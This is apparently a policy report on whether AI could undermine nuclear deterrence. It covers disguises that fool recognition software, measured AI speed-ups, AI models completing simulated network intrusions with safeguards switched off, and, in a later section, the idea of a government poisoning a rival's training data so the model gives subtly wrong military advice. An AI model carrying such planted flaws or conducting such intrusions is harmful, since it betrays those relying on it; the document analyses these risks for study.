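If a disguise has a 70 percent chance of fooling the finder's camera software and, independently, a 70 percent chance of fooling its radar software, it has a 49 percent chance of fooling both. With a third independent sensor that is just as easy to fool, the chance of fooling all three would be 34 percent. The finder gets this benefit only if it investigates everything that any one sensor reports, which also means more false alarms.

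Hiders can design disguises for more than one sensor. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) notes that a pattern affecting only visible light fails in infrared, and proposes a disguise that targets both. *MEC-Patch* (2026) also claims to deceive detectors that combine the two, under varying conditions. So adding an infrared camera makes deception harder but doesn't rule it out. A disguise would also have to work against radar, which neither study covers, whereas a metal roof blocks all three sensors.

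### From test vehicles to nuclear launchers

These programs would not be accurate enough for a disarming strike even without deception. The radar program's 99.6 percent accuracy is for naming a vehicle already in the image. If an attacker recognised each of 50 launchers with that probability, independently, and every strike then succeeded, it would have about an 82 percent chance of destroying them all. *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020) claimed at least 95 percent accuracy for objects such as construction vehicles. At exactly 95 percent, the chance of destroying all 50 launchers would be 8 percent, as in the earlier examples. Field camouflage would lower these chances further.

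However, that doesn't show real launchers are safe. Stein and colleagues had 303 pictures of camouflaged vehicles and one type of detector, while an intelligence agency might have years of secret images, several sensors and experienced analysts. A launcher is also much larger than a car or a tank and usually travels with other vehicles. An agency could also look at the same site hundreds of times, though it would repeat some mistakes.

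Decoys remain the largest gap in these experiments, which mostly test whether software can recognise a real vehicle under a disguise. An attacker also needs to know how often software would reject a good dummy launcher, and how many real launchers it would reject by mistake. Measuring both rates would require tests with realistic dummies alongside real launchers. Governments may have run such trials, but they would have good reason to keep the results secret.

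## Observed speed-ups in software, cyber operations, war and construction

Before an attacker can use recognition software that does well in a laboratory, somebody has to check it, connect it to real sensors and train people to use it. A defender's decoy or jammer has to go through similar stages. The worked examples in the theory section assumed that AI makes design four times faster and changes nothing else. Researchers have measured AI's effect on some of these stages, mostly in software, and the speed-up tends to get smaller as the work gets closer to a finished product.

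### Writing code and releasing it

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents that work alone on an assigned task. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all of them.

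| What programmers produced | Output with AI tools, relative to output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Requests to merge changes into a project | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The figure for releases leaves out agents that work alone because, as Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity*, they can't release software directly. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since a program can be long without being useful. But even without counting lines of code, the gain falls from 180 percent for commits to 30 percent for releases.

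Demirer and colleagues attribute the fall to the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. This number describes how easily one can replace the other. At zero, a project needs the two in fixed proportions, and at anything below one, unlimited code cannot make up for a shortage of reviewers. In a simplified version with a single stage and equal weights (the weights are invented),

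output = (½ × *A*⁻³ + ½ × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is the amount of code reaching the reviewers and *H* is the reviewers' effort, both equal to 1 before AI. Doubling *A* raises output by 21 percent, while making it infinite raises output by only 26 percent. After the first doubling, almost the only way to get more finished software is to speed up the review.

These figures measure output, so a programmer who releases 30 percent more software in a year may not finish an urgent project 30 percent faster. Most projects on GitHub also have no deadline, whereas a government that feared for its nuclear forces could assign many more reviewers. On the other hand, the study doesn't cover software that organisations write for their own use, which is probably closer to military software and may need more checking. Results from other studies of AI agents vary widely. Demirer and colleagues cite a randomised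 trial in which agents made experienced programmers 19 percent slower, and studies that found gains of 35 to 40 percent.

More releases don't necessarily mean more useful software, either. The number of new apps rose in most of the app stores studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. A defender could similarly produce many decoy designs without fooling the attacker more often.

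How thoroughly a military needs to test software depends on what the software does. An attacker that strikes without knowing that its software missed some launchers may lose its own cities, so it has a strong reason to test the software thoroughly. A defender that tries out a new schedule for moving launchers takes a much smaller risk. But a faulty update to the defender's command network could block its own order to retaliate, so the defender would have to test such updates just as carefully.

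### Designing, testing and making equipment

Software is by far the most advanced use of generative AI, so the gains in other kinds of engineering may be smaller. The clearest aerospace examples involve single parts. Ryan McClelland, an engineer at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, uses design software to shape brackets and mounts for space instruments. NASA reported in 2023 that the software could produce a design in an hour or two and that engineers could have a prototype within a week. Two hours is about 1 percent of a week, so designing such parts even faster would save almost no time.

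A bracket is also much easier to design than a missile, which has thousands of parts that have to work together. Engineers find many of a missile's design problems only by firing one.

AI and simulation can make each test more useful. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, flew AI pilots in a modified F-16 in 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Its teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in that time, but the aircraft flew only about twice a month. Intercept tests of American missile defences are much rarer, so an attacker could rewrite an interceptor's software every week and still wait more than a year to test it against a real target.

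It is hard to find public evidence that AI has shortened a whole aerospace programme, from first drawing to service. The delays to Sentinel and the Columbia class show how much time a programme can lose in supply chains and construction, where nobody has yet measured large gains from AI. Many of the decisions behind those delays came before the current AI tools, so the delays don't show that AI can't shorten a whole programme.

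### Attacks on simulated networks

Cyber operations probably have the shortest cycles of any part of this contest, because an attacker doesn't need a factory and a defender can sometimes fix a flaw just by installing an update.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026. A harder range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run.

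| Reported | Model | Simulated network | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower (includes industrial control systems) | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
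| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The run counts for Zero Energy come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per success, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6.2 Astra was therefore nearly three times as fast. The models had to analyse unfamiliar protocols, test their own hypotheses and build or repair tools, which they had not done on any earlier range.

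AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that the best models can complete, measured by the time an expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the doubling time for this length at 4.7 months as of February 2026, compared with AISI's estimate of eight months the previous November. At the newer rate, task length would grow nearly sixfold in a year. But a model that can handle tasks six times as long does not necessarily finish a given task six times faster, so this trend can't be used directly as a speed-up in the window formula.

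Favourable conditions also contributed to the Zero Energy result. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Security software ran automatically on the network, but no team was watching for intruders or responding to them. An error in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. They still had no passwords, but they had skipped a stage the range was meant to test. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, as saying that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, but that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

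### Finding flaws and repairing them

The best public measurement of automated repair comes from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, in which competing systems searched large programs for flaws that the organisers had planted. In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 of these flaws and repaired 43. Submitting a repair took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. The systems also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs.

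Some evidence also comes from working networks. Over two weeks, AISI staff used AI models to search a test copy of the institute's research platform. They found and fixed several problems, including a setting that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) describes trials of such models in British government cyber defence, and warns that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real ones. None of this work was a controlled comparison with human teams.

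Installing a repair can take much longer than writing it. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix known flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, such as remote-access gateways, and fully fixed only about 54 percent. Suppose writing a repair used to take five days (an invented figure) and AI cuts this to 45 minutes. If installation still takes 32 days, the total falls only from 37 days to 32. Haigh wants organisations to deal with flaws within hours, which would require them to change how they test and approve updates as well as how they write them.

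Some software repairs can take years even when a solution exists. LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'* reports that in December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that discoveries by AI companies threatened the encryption that protects sensitive information. The head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to aim to replace vulnerable encryption by January 2031, about four years later. About 70 percent of British internet traffic already uses the solution, but changing the internal networks of large, complicated organisations is slow. The NCSC's chief technology officer compared that work to preparing the world's computers for the year 2000.

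The encryption case is closer to the hidden-software example than most cyber incidents are. An attacker could exploit the discovery as soon as it had working software, while the defender would have to replace equipment and programs everywhere. The companies and governments made the danger public, but a state that had made the discovery alone might have kept it secret. None of them warned that nuclear codes are at risk, and militaries may use different encryption for those codes.

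A defender whose AI lags behind the attacker's may also miss flaws that the attacker's model can find. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were six to ten months behind the best models on cyber tasks. Later tests showed a narrower gap, but they did not cover the jump in ability that came with Mythos Preview. Even one generation can matter a great deal, since GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy but its successors solved it on every attempt. However, the defender can give its weaker model the network's plans, settings and source code, which the attacker has to discover or steal.

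### Why a nuclear command network is not a test range

Public evidence doesn't show whether a nuclear command network would be easier or harder to attack than Zero Energy. The answer depends mostly on how isolated the network is, how old it is, and how much of it is duplicated.

Isolation makes it harder for an attacker to get in. Trinkunas and Lin's *Introduction* describes hardwired systems that are separate from other communication networks and rely on human operators to detect attacks and issue warnings. AI that works through a network connection can't reach such a system without an insider, tampered equipment or some other physical route. Zero Energy offers no evidence about how much AI would speed up gaining access, because the models started with a connection to the network. But malware can still get into isolated systems. Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges and became public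 in 2010, reached machines that had no internet connection.

Old equipment helps the defender if it is too simple to hack or runs software that few outsiders have seen, but not if it has known flaws that nobody can repair, which make it a liability. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* explains that older industrial systems may be hard to update or unable to run modern security tools. The NCSC advises taking such systems offline, but a government can't easily do that with its only link to a submarine. Replacing the equipment would make updates easier but would also introduce new software with new flaws.

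In the AISI test, Zero Energy had no cloud services, which is unusual for a business today. This weakness of the test matters less here because a nuclear command network probably also keeps most of its systems on its own premises.

Duplication protects the network if the separate parts don't share flaws. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that states use several networks running on different frequencies and with different software. An attacker that gets into one still has to get into the others and cut them all off at about the same time.

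But the attacker might not need to cut them off for long. Winter-Levy suggested that a cyberattack could give the attacker time for the rest of a disarming strike. Long-range missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, so an attacker that delayed orders by an hour could catch many launchers before they left their garrisons, though the delay would achieve little against a submarine it had not found. Automated repair would come too late, since even the 45-minute average in DARPA's contest is longer than the missiles' flight. The defender's AI therefore helps mainly by finding flaws before a crisis. Once an attack has begun, the defender must rely on spare networks.

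To be ready for such a moment, the attacker has to break in early and stay hidden, perhaps for years. If the defender has a 10 percent chance each month of discovering the intrusion (an invented figure), the attacker has about a 28 percent chance of lasting a year undetected. If AI raises the monthly chance to 20 percent, the attacker's chance falls to about 7 percent. Faster break-ins would let the attacker return sooner after losing access, but every attempt gives the defender another chance to notice. Discovering malware in a nuclear command network could also itself cause a crisis.

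### Adaptation in Ukraine

Soldiers in the war between Russia and Ukraine adapt much faster than the nuclear programmes in the historical cases did. In March 2024 Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told a congressional committee that a new weapon there was at its most effective for only about two weeks before countermeasures appeared. His example was Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by satellite navigation. He said it hit its targets about 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used it, but 6 percent six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming. A Ukrainian military assessment that the Washington Post described that May suggests the decline took months rather than six weeks. Either way, Russia responded much faster than the United States did with Titan II, which took four years to get decoys.

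AI has helped both Russia and Ukraine get around jamming. A drone with image-recognition software can keep steering towards its target after it loses contact with its pilot. Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS estimated in 2025 that self-steering raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Her estimate did not come from a controlled trial, and results vary with weather, terrain and crew skill. That year, Ukrainian military intelligence reported that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, used AI to navigate and choose targets.

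Some of the most effective countermeasures in the war in Ukraine owed little to AI. Russia and Ukraine now both fly drones that trail a long optical fibre, which carries the pilot's commands without a radio signal that could be jammed. Since 2024 Russia has also mixed cheap foam and plywood decoys with its attack drones so that Ukrainian air defences waste ammunition on them. These decoys serve the same purpose as penetration aids on a nuclear missile, but an ordinary workshop can make them.

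There seem to be no good public figures on how much AI has shortened the cycle, as opposed to improving the weapons. Trinkunas and Lin call Ukraine's innovation "unprecedentedly rapid", but cite causes besides technology. When American supplies slowed, for example, Ukraine put more effort into its own cruise missiles and heavy drones. A government fighting for survival will also accept failures that a peacetime procurement office would not.

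Conditions in Ukraine shorten every delay in the window formula. A gunner can often see within minutes that a shell has missed, so the recognition lag may last only days. The Soviet Union probably took at least six years to learn how well the US Navy could track its submarines. If a nuclear defender took six years to learn of a threat, cutting its response time from six months to six weeks would shorten the total delay by only about 6 percent.

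Both armies also use up equipment by the thousand, so they can try something new in the next batch. A navy with a dozen SSBNs can't lose a few of them to find out which version of a decoy works. The war in Ukraine is therefore good evidence for how fast a state can change cheap equipment when it gets constant feedback. Decoy transmitters and jammers that protect mobile launchers might change almost as quickly in wartime, but submarines and silos would not.

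### How long the hardware takes

The best recent example of a speed-up on the attacker's side is a constellation of American reconnaissance satellites. Reuters reported in 2024 that SpaceX had signed a contract for it with the National Reconnaissance Office in 2021. Launches of the operational satellites began in May 2024, and the office said in 2025 that it had put more than 200 satellites into orbit in about two years. The details are secret, so outsiders don't know how well these satellites could follow a moving launcher.

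China began building three large silo fields in 2020 and had finished most of the construction by about 2022, with around 320 silos in all. Filling them has taken longer. In its annual report on China, published in December 2025, the Pentagon estimated that more than 100 of the silos held missiles.

The US Navy signed the main construction contract for its first Columbia-class submarines in November 2020. The first was due in October 2027, but a delay of about 17 months has moved delivery to early 2029. The submarine will then need trials before its first patrol.

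| Hardware | Which side it helps here | Time to build and field | Where it stood in 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reconnaissance satellites | Attacker | 3 years from contract to first operational launch | More than 200 satellites launched |
| Chinese silo fields | Defender | 2 to 3 years to build; more than 5 to fill | About 320 silos, more than 100 with missiles |
| First Columbia-class submarine | Defender | More than 8 years from contract to delivery | About 17 months late |
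| Mobile launchers | Defender | Months for one vehicle; often 10 years or more to re-equip a large force | Still the main Chinese and Russian way of hiding land-based missiles |
| Decoys | Defender | Weeks to months if simple; years if they have to fool several sensors | Both sides use simple ones in Ukraine |

The times for mobile launchers and decoys are rough judgements. The closest precedent for the launchers is Russia's road-mobile Yars missile, which entered service around 2010 and took more than ten years to replace its predecessor throughout the force.

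The table doesn't show that the attacker builds faster. China finished hundreds of silos in about the time SpaceX took to get from a contract to the first operational launch. A government can build even concrete structures quickly if they are simple and it builds many copies. Columbia-class submarines take a long time to build because each one is enormous and complicated, and few shipyards can build them.

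Production also speeds up once a factory is running. The American constellation took three years to reach its first operational launch, then grew to more than 200 satellites in far less time. The Golden Dome programme would depend on a similar speed-up if it went ahead with thousands of orbital interceptors. Likewise, a defending state with an open production line for launchers could respond much sooner than one that had closed its line.

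New hardware on one side doesn't always weaken the other side's newest hardware. Satellites that track missile trucks, for example, add little to the threat against silos. A defender that expects its trucks to be found can therefore start building silos before the satellites are ready, although accurate warheads would still threaten the silos.

### Fast and slow work on each side

An attacker that already has satellites, sonar and a large stock of images can improve its search mainly through software. Attacks on command networks can also be improved mainly through software. AI can shorten much of the software work, though the measurements from GitHub suggest that checking and releasing the code will limit the gain.

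The defender's quickest measures, such as moving launchers at different times, were already fast before AI, while building new submarines is mostly slow work. New decoys and software repairs fall in between because they can be designed quickly but take longer to manufacture or install.

Fast work therefore makes up a larger share of an attacker's typical improvement to existing equipment than of a defender's typical new countermeasure. This imbalance would be greatest after the defender had used up its quick measures.

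Present measurements suggest a smaller effect than the theory section's fourfold speed-up. If the 30 percent gain in releases meant that each side designed 1.3 times faster, which the study does not establish, the window in the hidden-software example would shrink from 3 years to about 2.8. Measured in attacker cycles, it would grow from 1.2 to about 1.4, compared with 2.25 under a fourfold speed-up. In the satellite example, the window would shrink from a year to about six and a half months, rather than closing as it does under a fourfold speed-up. These figures would change quickly if AI took over review and testing as well as writing. The attacker would then gain most in the software example, where those stages take up a larger part of its programme.

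## Scenario analyses of equal and unequal AI

A 30 percent rise in software releases is not enough to disarm a nuclear power, so writers who think AI could make that possible look to the 2030s, when it may be far more capable and one state may be well ahead of the others. They assume a certain AI lead, then reason step by step about what the attacker could build and how the defender would respond. This method can show which assumptions matter most and whether they are consistent. It is a much weaker guide to how likely the outcome is, because many of the numbers are the writers' own judgements or extrapolations from today's equipment.

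### A breakout in two to five years

Pimpale sets his scenario between 2032 and 2038. By then AI can do almost all routine office work and most programming, and either the United States or China is clearly ahead. The leading state uses AI to design satellites, underwater drones, missiles and interceptors, and tries to field them before its rival can respond. He estimates that the leading state could become capable of disarming its rival two to five years after gaining a large enough lead.

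Counterforce is easiest in a surprise attack in peacetime. Silos, airfields and ports are in known places, and Russian and Chinese mobile launchers are in their garrisons. The attacker has to find the few submarines at sea and hit everything else before the defender can fire. Missile defence has to stop whatever survives, and Pimpale thinks a major power could afford about 100,000 interceptors in orbit.

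That depends on Pimpale's forecast that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold. He supports the forecast with the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace.

| Spending | Share of each company's total | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28 to 48 percent | Mostly engineers' work, plus test facilities, propellant and hardware |
| Sales and administration | 21 to 22 percent | Finance, contracts, legal work, finding customers |
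| Production and launches | 31 to 51 percent | Technicians, production engineers, materials, parts |

Even if AI made research, development and administration free, total costs would fall only by a factor of two to three, because production costs would remain. A tenfold reduction would also require production costs to fall by between two thirds and four fifths. Pimpale responds that the price of parts also includes a lot of intellectual work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its physical components may cost only a few thousand. But part of the difference pays for qualification tests, which AI can't simply skip. The price is also high because manufacturers sell so few star trackers, and a large constellation would spread the fixed costs over more units even without AI.

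The difference between a threefold and a tenfold cost cut matters a great deal for the interceptors. At the Congressional Budget Office's price of $22 million each, replacing 100,000 of them every five years would cost $440 billion a year. A tenfold cut would lower that to $44 billion, but a threefold cut only to about $147 billion.

Besides money, an attacker needs time and may need more warheads. Pimpale allows three to five years to build the missile defences, so an attacker that needs them could break out in two years only if it started building before it had the lead. He describes a plan that Lieber and Press published in 2006 for a surprise American attack on Russia, which called for 2,890 warheads against 799 targets. The United States now deploys about 1,770. More accurate missiles would reduce the number needed. China's shortage is worse, because its roughly 620 warheads are too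 few to aim two at each of the 400 American land-based missiles.

The scenario's buildup would also be hard to keep secret. A surprise attack works best if the defender's launchers are in their garrisons, but thousands of interceptors in orbit would give the defender years of warning and a reason to move them out. Pimpale accepts that missile defence is hard to build covertly and thinks it fits better with an open bid for superiority, in which the attacker displays its new forces and the rival gives in without a war. But a rival with that much warning could keep its launchers on the road and more submarines at sea, and the attacker would then face the difficult searches that a surprise attack was supposed to avoid.

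Pimpale argues that better AI would let the attacker defeat each countermeasure faster than the defender could devise the next. This is more plausible for software than for hardware. The attacker also has to discover that a countermeasure has fooled it, and nothing automatically alerts an analyst who has mistaken a dummy for a launcher.

Pimpale shares some of these doubts. He writes that mass-producing interceptors depends on largely unwritten know-how, which AI may not be able to automate. He also thinks a disarming strike may never become fully reliable.

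### Near-certainty, cheap countermeasures and warning

Winter-Levy and Lalwani are more confident that deterrence will survive. In their interview with 80,000 Hours, they argued that the attacker needs near-certainty, that many countermeasures require little technology, and that the defender would see large construction projects in time to respond.

Lalwani asked listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100 percent certainty. The president would have to believe that no countermeasure had worked against the system, then order an attack that nobody could rehearse, using hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy added that the United States had nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union did and never used that advantage to attack it.

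However, how much certainty a leader would want before striking depends on the risk of waiting. Suppose a failed strike and an attack by the rival would do equal harm to the leader's country, and the leader cares only about avoiding that harm. If the strike has a 5 percent chance of failing and the leader sees a 1 percent chance that the rival will attack, waiting is safer. If a crisis raises the chance of attack to 30 percent, striking looks safer. The demand for near-certainty therefore protects a defender much better in peacetime than in a crisis.

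The argument about cheap countermeasures applies better to launchers and submarines than to decoy warheads or command networks, where defenders may need to know more about the attacker's sensors or their own software.

An attacker might also disguise what it builds. Pimpale suggests that a state could pass off nuclear weapons in orbit as data centres, although putting them there would break the Outer Space Treaty. He also mentions the possibility of turning Starlink, SpaceX's communication network, into a radar constellation. The defender would see the satellites but might not know what they could do, so the recognition lag could still be long.

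Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a window of vulnerability could still open if an attacker secretly got more out of the intelligence it already collects, or if AI advanced from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. Even then, he expects military adoption to lag behind the breakthrough, but he thinks nobody can know by how much.

### How large are AI leads?

Pimpale puts the present American lead over China at about seven months and thinks it could easily reverse. For states without leading AI companies, the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones may matter more. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the research organisation Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on Epoch's index of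 general ability. OpenAI released GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 more than eight months apart, though they are separated by about the same number of points, so the same gap in ability can correspond to quite different numbers of months.

The lag also depends on the task. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it was about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Edwards and Emberson's figure, the true lag is closer to eight months.

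Even an eight-month lag is far shorter than Pimpale assumes for Russia. He expects Russia to rely on open models several years behind the best ones, because depending on another country's commercial AI would be a serious security risk. Today, a Russian laboratory can download a model that is only months behind. The lag could still grow to years if companies stopped publishing their strongest models. Governments might demand this once they saw the models as military assets.

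A state also needs more than access to a model to put it to military use. It needs enough chips to run many copies. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a shortage of computing power might keep China from competing with the United States even if both had the same models. The defender also needs data about its own forces, engineers who can check the results, and factories that can make what the AI designs.

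A state that uses a rival's model to design its decoys also has to trust that model. Pimpale describes how a government could corrupt training data so that a model gives subtly wrong advice on military engineering. The state designing the decoys would have trouble ruling this out.

The attacker's effective lead is therefore its lead in models, plus or minus the difference in how long the two sides take to put models to use. Suppose a defender gets equally good models eight months after the attacker. If the attacker's military takes one year to put a model to use and the defender's takes three, the attacker's effective lead is 32 months. If the attacker takes three years and the defender takes one, the defender is 16 months ahead despite its worse models.

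A seven-month lead could also become more valuable if AI speeds up its own development, as Pimpale expects. If progress became eight times as fast, seven months would contain as much progress as 56 months do now. Seven months would still be short compared with the time needed to build a satellite constellation, but very long in a contest between cyberattacks and repairs. Espionage could reduce the lead, because a state that stole a finished model would not have to train its own.

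### Three kinds of defender

The forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers how American AI might affect China, Russia and small nuclear powers. It argues that nuclear weapons give a state time, which is useful only if the state can use it to develop its AI and make its forces harder to destroy.

The essay concludes that the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent if the two countries had roughly equal AI. China has its own AI industry and could use it to automate factories and design new weapons. Each improvement would make an American attack less certain to succeed, which would give China time to make the next one.

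This is convincing for satellites and interceptors but less so for hidden software, because China could have equal AI and still not know what the United States has done with its secret images and recordings.

Open-weight models could also make roughly equal AI common among other rivals. India and Pakistan, for example, can download the same models, so differences in satellites, computing power and military skill may matter more between them than differences in AI.

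**Lagging AI.** According to the essay, the United States might not need to disarm Russia, because it could instead outgrow Russia until the Russian state became vulnerable to political collapse, as the Soviet Union did. But Russia kept a large nuclear arsenal through the Soviet collapse and the poverty that followed, which counts against this argument. Economic decline can still weaken a deterrent. Pimpale notes that Russia's early-warning system deteriorated for a time after 1991.

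A lagging defender could also try to narrow the attacker's AI lead by stealing models, disrupting chip supplies or sabotaging training. Pimpale thinks combining several kinds of cyberattack might delay the leader by several months. That would cancel much of a seven-month lead but little of one lasting several years, so the defender would have to act early, before it knew how dangerous the lead would become. Physical attacks on data centres might do more damage, but they could start a war.

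Delaney estimates the chance that such sabotage would work by multiplying three probabilities. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would respond with attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and, if it did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The product is about 25 percent. Raising each probability by ten percentage points would give 39 percent, and lowering each by ten would give 15 percent. Many scenario numbers come from calculations like this one. Delaney presents his probabilities as personal judgments, and no existing data could show which of the three results is right.

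**Almost no AI.** According to the essay, small nuclear powers would be much easier to disarm or dominate because they have fewer warheads, less varied forces and more dependence on other countries. The claim about dominance seems too strong. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic power but very limited ability to make it do what they want. If a thousandfold advantage gives so little leverage, AI-driven growth might not add much as long as the smaller country's arsenal survives.

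The essay is more convincing about a disarming strike. A small power can dig tunnels and build dummies without AI, but it can't withstand many losses, and even a modest missile defence might stop the few missiles it had left. Its safety depends heavily on countermeasures it prepares long before it sees a specific threat, and on what it can do within days of becoming alarmed.

### Countermeasures that take hours or days

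Even without AI, any defender with mobile forces can move them out of their bases, and any government can change when its forces would fire and who may order them to.

| Measure | How it narrows the window | Where it falls short | Added danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersal | The attacker no longer knows where launchers, bombers and submarines are | Crews and vehicles wear out; submarines need repairs | Accidents; the attacker may think the defender is preparing to strike |
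| Higher alert | Forces can leave their bases or fire sooner | Hard to keep up for years | Tired crews; the rival may raise its own alert |
| Launch on warning | Missiles leave before the attacker's warheads land | The warning may come too late or not at all | A false alarm could start a nuclear war |
| Delegated launch authority | Crews can retaliate even if they lose contact with the capital | Doesn't stop the attacker from destroying the missiles | A local commander may fire by mistake or without good reason |

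Dispersal is the most direct counter to a surprise attack on launchers in their garrisons. Some launchers can leave within hours, and ready submarines can put to sea within days.

But the defender has to keep up these precautions for as long as it is vulnerable, which could be years. From about 1960, the United States kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all. Two of these aircraft crashed with hydrogen bombs aboard, in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that driving mobile launchers faster and communicating with them less would also increase the risk of accidents. A crew that keeps radio silence is harder to reach if a mistaken order has to be cancelled.

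Launch on warning can protect silos that cannot move. Pimpale breaks it into six steps: detecting an attack, passing on the evidence, judging it, sending the order, firing the missiles and getting them a safe distance away. These steps must take no more than about 30 minutes in total if the attacking missiles fly between continents. Missiles fired on a low, flat path from a submarine near the coast could reach even targets 3,000 kilometres inland within ten minutes. Lieber and Press expected Russian leaders to need at least 15 minutes to understand an attack and respond. On that estimate, launch on warning would fail against the fastest missiles unless leaders had decided in advance how to react. But the attacker would need enough submarines in position to hit the silos quickly, and an unusual number at sea might raise suspicion.

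According to Pimpale, the three largest nuclear powers all keep this option open, though each might wait for a nuclear explosion before firing everything. A 1981 American directive kept the policy of not relying on irrevocable launches on warning. In 1997 a White House official said the policy was to confirm an attack by actual detonations. Under Russia's 2024 policy, reliable information about a massive air and space attack crossing its border may justify nuclear use. A Chinese military document describes firing after China confirms an enemy launch but before the warheads land.

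Warning systems have failed in serious ways. In 1967 a solar flare disabled American early-warning radars, and leaders briefly suspected Soviet jamming. Around 1980 a caller told Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, that hundreds of missiles were on their way. About a minute before he planned to ring the president, he learned it was a false alarm. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch after detecting sunlight reflected from clouds. In all three cases, people had enough time or enough doubt to avoid retaliating.

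Because real attacks are rare, even a fairly reliable warning is hard to interpret. Suppose that in a given year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a real attack and a 1 in 50 chance of a convincing false alarm. If the system detects every real attack, only about 5 percent of convincing warnings are real. A leader who always fired on such a warning would start about 20 mistaken nuclear wars for every real attack answered. Better sensors and more time to check would both reduce this danger.

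AI might help people compare the evidence, but a person with two minutes to review its conclusion may only be able to approve it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls human involvement necessary but insufficient, and notes that nuclear-armed states have not agreed on what it means in practice.

Delegating launch authority to commanders could defeat a cyberattack that delayed orders, but more people could then start a nuclear war. If each of 50 commanders had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance each year of launching by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in ten years would be about 5 percent.

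A government can reduce this risk by making the delegation conditional. Pimpale writes that the Soviet Perimeter system let officers in a bunker take over launch authority if nobody could reach the leadership. According to a retired Soviet general, planners also considered a fully automatic version but judged the risk of an accidental war too great.

If the defender adopts launch on warning or delegates launch authority, the attacker has more reason to fear a mistaken launch, which could make a risky strike look safer than waiting. Keeping more submarines at sea and some launchers away from their garrisons in peacetime would cost more, but it would not require leaders to decide any faster.
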